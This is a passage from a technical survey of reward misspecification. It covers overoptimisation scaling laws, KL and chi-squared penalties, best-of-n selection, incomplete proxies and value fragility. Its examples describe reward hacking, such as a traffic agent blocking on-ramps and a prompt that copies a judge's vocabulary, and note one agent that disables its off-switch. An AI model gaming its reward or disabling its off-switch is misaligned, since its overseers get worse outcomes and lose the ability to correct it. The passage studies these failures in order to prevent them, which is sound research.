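The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. A larger a means larger early gains, and a larger b means they fade sooner. Under the first formula, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it is largest at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the gain falls below zero, the policy is worse than the one it started from, and neither formula limits how much worse it can get.

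Best-of-n sampling moves away from the initial policy very slowly as n grows, because its KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the true reward peaks at about 147 candidates, and the gain disappears at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so optimisation did less damage. Larger policies had less to gain from optimisation, but their true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

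Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for similar gains, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the true reward and an independent error both follow normal distributions, a fixed share of every proxy gain is real:

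Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

More optimisation lowers the true reward only if the proxy's errors get worse for the behaviour that optimisation produces. Otherwise, more optimisation would always help, though by less than the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns to favour long answers because longer answers were better in its training data, and still favours them after extra length has stopped helping.

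*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimise for a given amount of data. In their model, the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy's KL divergence is at most K and the reward data consist of M comparisons, the gain in true reward satisfies

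gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a policy can't reliably pick out good answers that nobody compared. With p = 0.01, going from 30,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit from 3.6σ to 4.7σ, and the KL divergence worth using from 6.4 to 11. Optimising further brings no guaranteed benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

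### Why the curve turns

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. Each policy is described by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and a policy's value changes at a constant rate along any straight line through it. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which value rises fastest. Optimisation follows the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then continues along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

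Suppose an agent has a single state and can do job A, do job B or wait. The true rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for waiting, but the proxy swaps the rewards of the two jobs. The agent starts by choosing at random.

| Stage | Wait | Job A | Job B | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No waiting left | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
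| Full optimisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At first the agent replaces waiting with job B, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once it has stopped waiting, it can raise the proxy further only by giving up job A, which loses all the true reward it had gained.

For the same amount of change in behaviour, the proxy rises only half as fast in the second stage. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop optimising. Designers need an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. They stop when the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. In the example, the angle is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87, so they would stop when the agent no longer waits, with a true reward of 0.67.

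The rule is cautious because it has to work for every true reward within the angle θ. If the true rewards had been 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, full optimisation would have earned 0.90, but the rule would have stopped at 0.77.

The experiments used small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random decision processes. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them, so a wrong reward often did no damage of this kind even under strong optimisation. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule is guaranteed to prevent a fall only if designers do not underestimate the angle.

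### How rare errors can defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the proxy is still fairly accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it can do so depends on how common very large proxy errors are under the starting policy. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise, as with a normal distribution.

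If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward is also light-tailed and has no maximum.

Suppose the true reward of a language model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error to it. In the heavy-tailed case, the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. A new policy could raise the share of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the light-tailed case, the errors have the same normal distribution as the true reward.

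| Errors | New policy | KL divergence | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | Errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers | 0.15 | 15 | 0 |
| Heavy-tailed | Errors above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of answers | 0.0003 | 15 | 0 |
| Normal | Best policy at the same KL as the first row | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Normal | Best policy with the same proxy gain | 56 | 15 | 7.5 |

The policies in the first two rows gain no true reward because answers with huge errors are, on average, no better than any others. The second policy has the same proxy gain as the first but a far smaller KL divergence, because very few of these answers are enough to produce that gain. When the errors are normally distributed, half of any proxy gain is a gain in true reward.

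The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, so the true reward could still improve. They are more worried about training that caps the KL divergence. Under a cap, making a rare exploit more extreme raises the proxy reward without increasing the divergence, and the gain in true reward may end up near zero.

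Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it can introduce a new error. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

The researchers also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open-source reward models. Most of the sets of scores they sampled looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for answers with unusually high scores, but a policy that gave the highest-scoring answer 1 per cent of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. They could not search every possible answer, so some with more extreme scores may exist.

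The guarantee requires errors to be independent of true reward as well as light-tailed, so light tails alone don't prevent the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but its errors occur only on answers of middling quality. Choosing answers with ever higher proxy scores then selects these middling answers, and the gain in true reward shrinks to nothing. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains the earlier experiments.

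### What a correlation can guarantee

The heavy-tailed policies look harmless because KL divergence gives little weight to a rare answer that becomes slightly less rare. The *χ² divergence* gives it much more:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

Here μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and a base policy, each scaled to add up to 1. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the divergences are summed over answers instead. As the exploit becomes more extreme, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, while the χ² divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million.

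*Correlated Proxies* uses this measure to limit the damage from a proxy that is reasonable under ordinary behaviour. It calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Its errors on other states and actions can be any size. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when cars behave like human drivers. An agent trained to maximise average speed uses its cars to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves faster while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

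If the new policy only visits states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, its true reward satisfies

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1−r²)χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The bound follows from writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an unrelated remainder. Changing the policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √χ², so any larger gain in the proxy must come partly from the true reward.

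Suppose the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If the χ² divergence is 5, the true gain is at least 0.82. If the divergence is 20, the lower bound is −0.85, so the true reward may have fallen. This is a reason to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward, and to make the penalty larger when the correlation is weaker.

The penalty also has to cover the states an agent reaches, because small changes in its actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy counted the cost of insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but patients' blood glucose went far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* therefore compared penalties on actions alone with penalties on both the actions taken and the states visited, except in language-model training, where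 the two are equivalent because each answer is a single decision. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
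| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

In the glucose simulation, the χ² penalty achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. The KL penalty on actions achieved none of it, but still prevented the disaster in all three cases. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which developers would not normally know.

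Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They split the true reward instead of the proxy, which gives

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2, this raises the lower bound on the true gain from 0.82 to 1.0 when χ² is 5, but only from −0.85 to −0.80 when χ² is 20.

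Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case results than the earlier method, with similar true rewards. They found that the earlier method's agents sometimes reached situations the base policy never did, partly because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training. Training it more reduced the problem. The worst-case scores exclude the runs in which agents reached such situations, even though the correlation doesn't limit how much can be lost there.

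### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, the number of candidates, n, sets the strength of optimisation, since there is no penalty to adjust. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case the loss grows at least in proportion to √n × ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error over the language model's ordinary answers.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reward model scores every answer correctly except one bad answer, which it scores just above the rest. If the bad answer makes up a share 3/n of the language model's output, it has a 95 per cent chance of appearing among n candidates, and it will then be selected because it has the highest score. An answer that rare can be wrong by ε√(n/3) without raising the root-mean-square error above ε. With ε = 0.01 and n = 300, for example, selecting the bad answer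 can lose about 0.1.

| Candidates (n) | Share of bad answers | Error on the bad answer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Each row uses a different reward model, chosen to be as harmful as possible for that row's n. With any single reward model, the loss would stop growing once n was so large that the bad answer turned up almost every time.

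Poor coverage again makes some loss unavoidable. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) restates an earlier result that in the worst case any method loses at least ¼√C × ε, where C measures coverage of the better policy the method is compared with. C doesn't depend on the number of candidates, n, so a better selection method need not do worse as n grows. One method comes within a constant factor of this lower bound by using a χ² penalty to avoid relying too heavily on rare high scores.

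Another approach is to add random noise to each score before picking the highest. Jain and colleagues did this originally to protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model. With a suitable kind of noise, the result approaches the KL-penalised policy as the number of candidates n grows, with an optimisation pressure β equal to one divided by the size of the noise, so extra candidates eventually stop adding pressure. In the earlier example where one answer in a thousand was bad, choosing the best of 3,000 answers without noise gives a bad one 95 per cent of the time. With noise of size 0.2 (β = 5), the figure levels off at the 13 per cent calculated earlier as more candidates are added.

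The amount of noise is hard to choose because the best amount depends on ε and C, which developers rarely know. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a procedure called HedgeTune to find the right setting, but this kind of tuning needs a separate measure of true reward.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that look unusual to a predictor trained on typical ones. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, kept rising as more candidate answers were sampled, whereas under ordinary best-of-n sampling it rose and then fell.

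Results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softer selection among 75 candidate actions. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8 per cent of the time, and some settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of this gain, and no setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of error.

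### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimise a language model by rewriting its standing instructions, and this too can exploit a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt change that raised the share of explanations a judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

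Wahi compares this with training a model's weights and with best-of-n selection. In all three cases, if the proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, a policy at KL divergence K from the start can increase the average overestimate by at most M√(K/2). With M = 1, this limit is 0.1 at K = 0.02 and reaches 1, the full width of the range, at K = 2, which best-of-n sampling can reach with about 20 candidates. The bound does not apply to the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, because they have no maximum.

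A small calculation shows why distance alone can't rank the three methods. A language model has five possible outputs. One of two proxies overrates two rare outputs, and the other overrates the most common one.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy with rare errors | Proxy with a common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
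| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31. To represent weight training, Wahi used the KL-penalised policy and raised β to 20. With the rare errors, the policy's true reward rose to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. Best-of-n selection peaked at 0.68 and fell towards 0.10 as it settled on output e. A still larger β would also lead the KL-penalised policy to output e, so its smaller fall doesn't mean weight training is safer.

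For prompts, Wahi used a restricted set of policies that could shift probability only in a fixed pattern. This method ended at 0.60 because it could not concentrate entirely on output e. With the common error, the restriction gave no protection, and the true reward fell to 0.04 because the policies could easily move towards output a. Weight training and selection also did worse than the starting policy, with no initial rise.

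Real prompts don't follow such a neat pattern, so the calculation can't show how vulnerable they are. Limiting the length of a prompt or the number of edits is no substitute for limiting KL divergence, because one line of instructions can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may hardly affect it.

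## Rewards that leave out something people value

A proxy can do as much harm by leaving out something people value as by overrating something, which was the problem in most of the examples so far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start.

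In one example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention is limited, the example caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

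Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. As the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the true utility rises from 16 to a peak of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the other two are at 0. The true utility is then 14.1, less than at the start.

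### An example with two attributes

The loss can be far larger when a neglected attribute can fall below zero and do active harm. Suppose an agent manages a region's water. Farm output a and river health b can't add up to more than 4, so each extra unit of one takes a unit from the other. The true utility is

U = (1 − 2^(−a)) + (1 − 2^(−b))

Each extra unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the one before. Raising river health from 0 to 1 adds 0.5, while letting it fall from 0 to −1 loses 1, and letting it fall further to −2 loses another 2. The proxy includes only the term for farm output.

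| Farm output | River health | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 3 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.98 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.996 | −14.00 |

The agent does some good at first. But between the third row and the last, it gains only 0.06 on the proxy and loses 14.9 in true utility.

According to the general theorem, the agent will eventually push utility below any given level if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. For example, among the feasible states with a utility of at least 1, the one with the highest proxy score has a farm output of about 3.9. The agent can raise the score further by moving a little more water from the river to the farms, but any state with a higher score must have a utility below 1. An agent that maximises the proxy score will therefore end with utility below 1. The same argument works for a utility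 of −10 or −1,000.

The proof holds however the agent optimises, but it relies on several assumptions. The table shows how the water example would change without each of them.

| Assumption | Without it |
|---|---|
| People always want more of every attribute | If river health stopped mattering below 0, utility would end near 1 |
| The attributes compete for limited resources | Farm output could rise without harming the river |
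| The proxy ignores at least one attribute | With the true utility as its reward, the agent would stop at 2 and 2 |
| The proxy never changes | The designers could switch the agent off at 2 and 2 |
| The agent pushes the proxy as high as possible | The agent might stop while people were still gaining |
| States that are extreme in any attribute are either impossible or bad | If a unit of farm output were always worth a unit of river health, utility would never change |
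| A neglected attribute can fall far enough | If river health could not go below 0, utility would end at 0.94 |

The assumption about extreme states is the least obvious. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Without the assumption, an agent can optimise some incomplete proxy without limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

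This result is consistent with the modest bound on the loss from a reward that is slightly wrong everywhere, because the proxy here is very wrong in the states the agent reaches. Its error comes from ignoring the river. That error varies by only 0.125 between a river health of 3 and 2, so designers who checked the proxy near the starting point would find it almost perfect. Across all the states in the table, the error varies by 15.9. The agent could lose at most that much by choosing among them, and it loses 15.5.

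### Counting everything but weighing it wrongly

The philosopher Sven Neth has criticised this model for considering only proxies that omit attributes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that if the attributes have limits, then for any efficient state, however little people value it, some proxy of this kind leads there. For example, an agent running a restaurant and rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

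Every row in the water table is efficient, so a proxy that includes the river can still lead to the last one. How wrong its weights have to be depends on its formula. If the proxy keeps the formula for true utility but doubles the weight on farm output, the agent stops at 2.5 and 1.5, and people lose only 0.03. The weight would have to be 4,096 times too large for the agent to reach the last row. But if each unit of an attribute adds the same amount to the proxy, however much there already is, an extra 1 per cent of weight on farm output is enough, because every unit taken from the river raises the proxy by the same small amount. This proxy's weights are nearly equal, as they should be, but its formula doesn't reflect that the river matters more as its condition gets worse.

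### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider preventing the agent from changing any attribute the proxy leaves out. If designers set the proxy equal to the true utility with those attributes fixed at their present levels, every gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. But the agent may then have little room to improve anything. In the water example it can do nothing useful, because farm output can't rise above 1 while river health stays at 3. It is also hard to keep an agent from changing a large number of things that nobody has listed.

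*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tests a way to discourage side effects without listing them in advance. The method penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue various other goals, compared with doing nothing. In small grid environments, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner where it couldn't be retrieved. The simplest version of the agent still disabled its off-switch in one environment, because the penalty was calculated only one step ahead.

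The choice of comparison also matters. An agent that is rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and penalised for any difference from a world in which it never acted may save the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back. Turner and his co-authors avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as conditions change. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an agent might destroy a great deal of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. The only safe choice in that case is to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result for an agent that never wastes resources. At each update, the designers reward the attributes that currently bring people the most benefit per unit of resources. At the start of the water example, an extra unit of farm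 output is worth about four times as much as an extra unit of river health, so the designers should reward farm output. When both attributes are at 2, an extra unit of either is worth the same, and the designers should stop the agent.

This guarantees improvement as long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and does not interfere with the updates. Combining the two remedies guarantees that the process converges on the best possible state, provided the designers always reward the most and least beneficial attributes together and the agent holds all the others fixed. For both guarantees, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that benefits diminish smoothly and that a mixture of two feasible states is always feasible. The designers must also know how much each attribute currently matters, including those they left out of the proxy.

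### What to compare a loss with

Value loss compares an agent with the best possible policy, so it can be positive even when the agent has helped. If the water agent stops with farm output at 2.8 and river health at 1.2, people lose 0.08 compared with the best outcome but gain 0.05 compared with the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theoretical work on misalignment often fails to make this distinction, and they recommend two other reference values.

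The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. An outcome below it is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The *orthogonal value*, which is much worse, is the average value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the probability distribution over such courses of events must be independent of the true reward and have the shortest possible description as a computer program.

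Marklund and colleagues calculate both for a 48-by-48 grid with one best square and one worst square, each placed at random. The reward is close to 1 near the best square and close to −1 near the worst. People have already moved the world fairly close to the best square, and without the agent they would keep moving it closer. The reference values for γ = 0.9 are as follows.

| Reference value | What happens | Value in the grid |
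|---|---|---|
| Best case | A fully informed agent does what people want | At most 10 |
| Baseline | Nobody deploys the agent | About 7.8 |
| Orthogonal | Events are unrelated to what people want | 0 |
| Worst case | A fully informed agent does the opposite of what people want | At least −10 |

About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the progress people would make later. The orthogonal value is 0 because a path chosen without regard to people's wishes is as likely to pass near the worst square as near the best.

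The degree of catastrophe is the share of the distance from baseline to orthogonal value that the agent covers:

Degree = (baseline value − achieved value) / (baseline value − orthogonal value)

An agent worth 7 points is catastrophic to a degree of about 0.1, and one worth 0.8 points to a degree of about 0.9. An agent worth more than 7.8 points is not catastrophic, even if a better policy was available.

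They choose the orthogonal value over the worst case because they are concerned with an agent that harms people as a by-product of some other goal, not one that aims to harm them. They illustrate the difference with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Suppose a designer who fears spiders has spent a long time building a city. If every block in the world became random, the loss of the city would be a catastrophe, but still much better than the worst case, a city in which every building looks like a giant spider.

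A player that pressed buttons at random would be a poor substitute for the orthogonal value, because it would probably leave the city almost untouched. But the definition also has a weakness, because the shortest description depends on the programming language. In principle, someone could design a language in which the ideal city had the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues expect any commonly used language to give a similar answer, but their argument is informal.

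### Losing half the attainable value

An agent with no information about the true reward can't guarantee that it will lose less than half the attainable value. Turner proves this in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measuring loss as a share of the gap in value between the best and worst policies. Reversing the sign of a reward function swaps its best and worst policies, so any policy that loses a share x under a reward function loses 1−x under its reverse. One of those shares must be at least one half.

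Suppose an agent can move between two rooms and can't find out which one people want it to be in. If it always stays in one room, it may lose all the value. If it alternates, it loses about half, whichever room they prefer. The theorem applies whenever the possible true rewards include some reward function and its reverse, and the agent's choices affect how much of that reward it gets. It would apply, for example, if a designer knew only that each state's reward was between 0 and 1.

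Losing half the range of possible value can be disastrous. In Marklund and colleagues' grid, the orthogonal value is 0, halfway between the limits of 10 and −10. Falling to 0 from the baseline would undo everything people had achieved.

The theorem also applies to doing nothing if people's wishes could be anything. But we can usually rule some wishes out, because the present state of the world is evidence of what people want. Someone who finds a carefully built city can reasonably assume that its builders did not want rubble. Marklund and colleagues rely on this to argue that the baseline is usually much better than the orthogonal value.

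Correcting the agent later can limit how much value is lost. Suppose people can give the agent the best policy for the true reward after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps. Turner proves that the share of value lost is at most 1 − γ^(t+k). If γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, this limit is about 14 per cent. The limit no longer holds if the agent has to make an irreversible choice before anyone corrects it.

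### Is value fragile?

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile, because losing just one part of it could leave the future worthless. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays from that year, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would matter most. An agent that shared every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. An agent that did not value conscious experience might keep making discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky did not claim that every omission would be this bad.

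The argument is strongest if the parts of value multiply rather than add. Suppose value has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If an agent achieves nine perfectly and the tenth not at all, the sum is nine-tenths of its maximum but the product is zero. All the value is then lost even though the neglected part has not fallen below zero, as river health did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a reason to expect a neglected part to vanish. If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could take resources from it to raise the proxy.

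Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that such examples show what happens when part of human value is missing altogether, and are weak evidence about smaller errors. Grace compares values with faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, and a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever do. Similarly, a person writing down human values might forget boredom, while a system that learns from a large amount of human data is more likely to get many things slightly wrong. Grace adds that people's values also differ, so if an AI system's values fell within the range of human variation, a future shaped by them need be no worse than one shaped by another person's.

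The examples above give this reply some support. Doubling the weight on farm output lost only 0.03 out of 1.5 when the rest of the formula was right. Even if value has ten parts that multiply, an agent that achieves 95 per cent of each keeps 60 per cent of the total.

Yudkowsky and Grace therefore disagree partly about what kind of error to expect. Yudkowsky's examples suit a reward that someone writes by hand, and Grace's suit one learned from data. But a learned reward can also be badly wrong in rare cases, as the clinical auditor was about invented vital signs. The comparison with an image generator also favours Grace's argument, because an image generator produces faces like those in its training data, while an optimiser selects whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like the data. Grace's analogy is therefore less reassuring the harder the agent optimises and the further it can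 move the world from the conditions in which people checked its values.

Yudkowsky and Grace also use different standards of comparison. Yudkowsky measures loss against the best future humanity could have, so a future can lose most of its potential value and still be better than the present. In the point about human variation, Grace compares a future shaped by AI with one shaped by other people, which may also fall far short of the best.

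Cross and colleagues prove a result that seems to favour Yudkowsky. In their model, a proxy can match human values as closely as anyone likes in all but a tiny share of situations and still give its highest score to the state people consider worst. They prove this by adding a narrow spike to the proxy at that state. They concede that this is not a natural kind of error, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To work out how often training would produce a dangerous proxy, researchers would need a probability for each proxy it might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simpler proxies a higher probability, but the answer would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

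## Losses measured in trained agents

Experiments on trained agents support both the low and the very high estimates of value loss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine plausible proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. Larger networks earned less true reward under five of the proxies, and under four of those five the drop was abrupt.

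| Task | What the proxy got wrong | Kind of error | Fall in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | Weight | None |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Weight | Abrupt |
| Traffic | Used average speed instead of journey time | Quantity | Abrupt |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near a merge | Scope | Abrupt |
| Epidemic | Penalised harm to health too little | Weight | None |
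| Epidemic | Ignored political cost | Quantity | Abrupt |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gave smooth movement too little weight | Weight | None |
| Riverraid | Penalised shooting | Quantity | None |
| Diabetes | Used health risk instead of cost | Quantity | Gradual |

Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the other five. That fits the water example, where doubling one weight caused very little loss as long as the rest of the formula was right. But the researchers chose these nine proxies by hand, so the proportions are weak evidence about proxies in general.

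The abrupt falls happened when larger networks learned a different kind of behaviour. Under the proxy that rewarded average speed, small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept it waiting on the ramp, as in the traffic example from *Correlated Proxies*. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions well before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, but at a high political cost that the proxy did not include. Extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted either change.

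Making agents more capable in other ways had similar effects. In Riverraid, longer training under the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it under the same proxy. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in language models. The true reward also fell when cars could control their acceleration more finely, and fell slightly when there was more testing for infection in the epidemic task. The proxy reward stayed about the same in both cases, so a designer watching only the proxy would have missed the drop.

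Most of the harmful proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even when measured on the behaviour of the fully trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector they reported in detail scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

In the diabetes experiment, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after counting the hospital visits they prevented. This is a loss only if the true reward reflects the wishes of a patient who cares most about cost. A different diabetes experiment, in *Correlated Proxies*, uses health as the true reward and includes cost in the proxy.

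### Offline agents that ignore a wrong reward

Some agents do well even when the reward is completely wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn only from a fixed log of past behaviour. They replaced the rewards in the log with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In a task where a simulated robot has to hop forward as fast as possible without falling, agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the log, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

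The explanation has two parts. First, offline algorithms are usually pessimistic about anything the log doesn't cover, so in effect the agent maximises whatever reward it gets while trying to stay within the states and actions in the log. Second, the log contains information about what people want. Each attempt at hopping ended when the robot fell, so an agent can stay within the log for a long time only by staying upright.

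Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robots in the log earned a true reward of 0.8 per step while hopping. With the sign reversed, hopping forever is worth −80. If the robot lets itself fall, it earns 0 for ten steps and then reaches states that the log doesn't cover. A pessimistic algorithm gives those states the lowest possible value, −100, which is about −90 after discounting. The agent therefore keeps hopping, even though the reward penalises every hop. But if the log also contains robots that shuffle along for a true reward of 0.3 per step, the reversed value of shuffling is −30. The agent will then shuffle and lose 50 of the 80 points it could have earned.

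The experiments show the same limits. In a running task where every recorded attempt lasted exactly 1,000 steps, an agent could stay within the logged behaviour without running well. Agents trained on wrong rewards in this task mostly did no better than the policy in the log. When the log mixed behaviour from many policies, they generally did worse than agents trained on the true reward.

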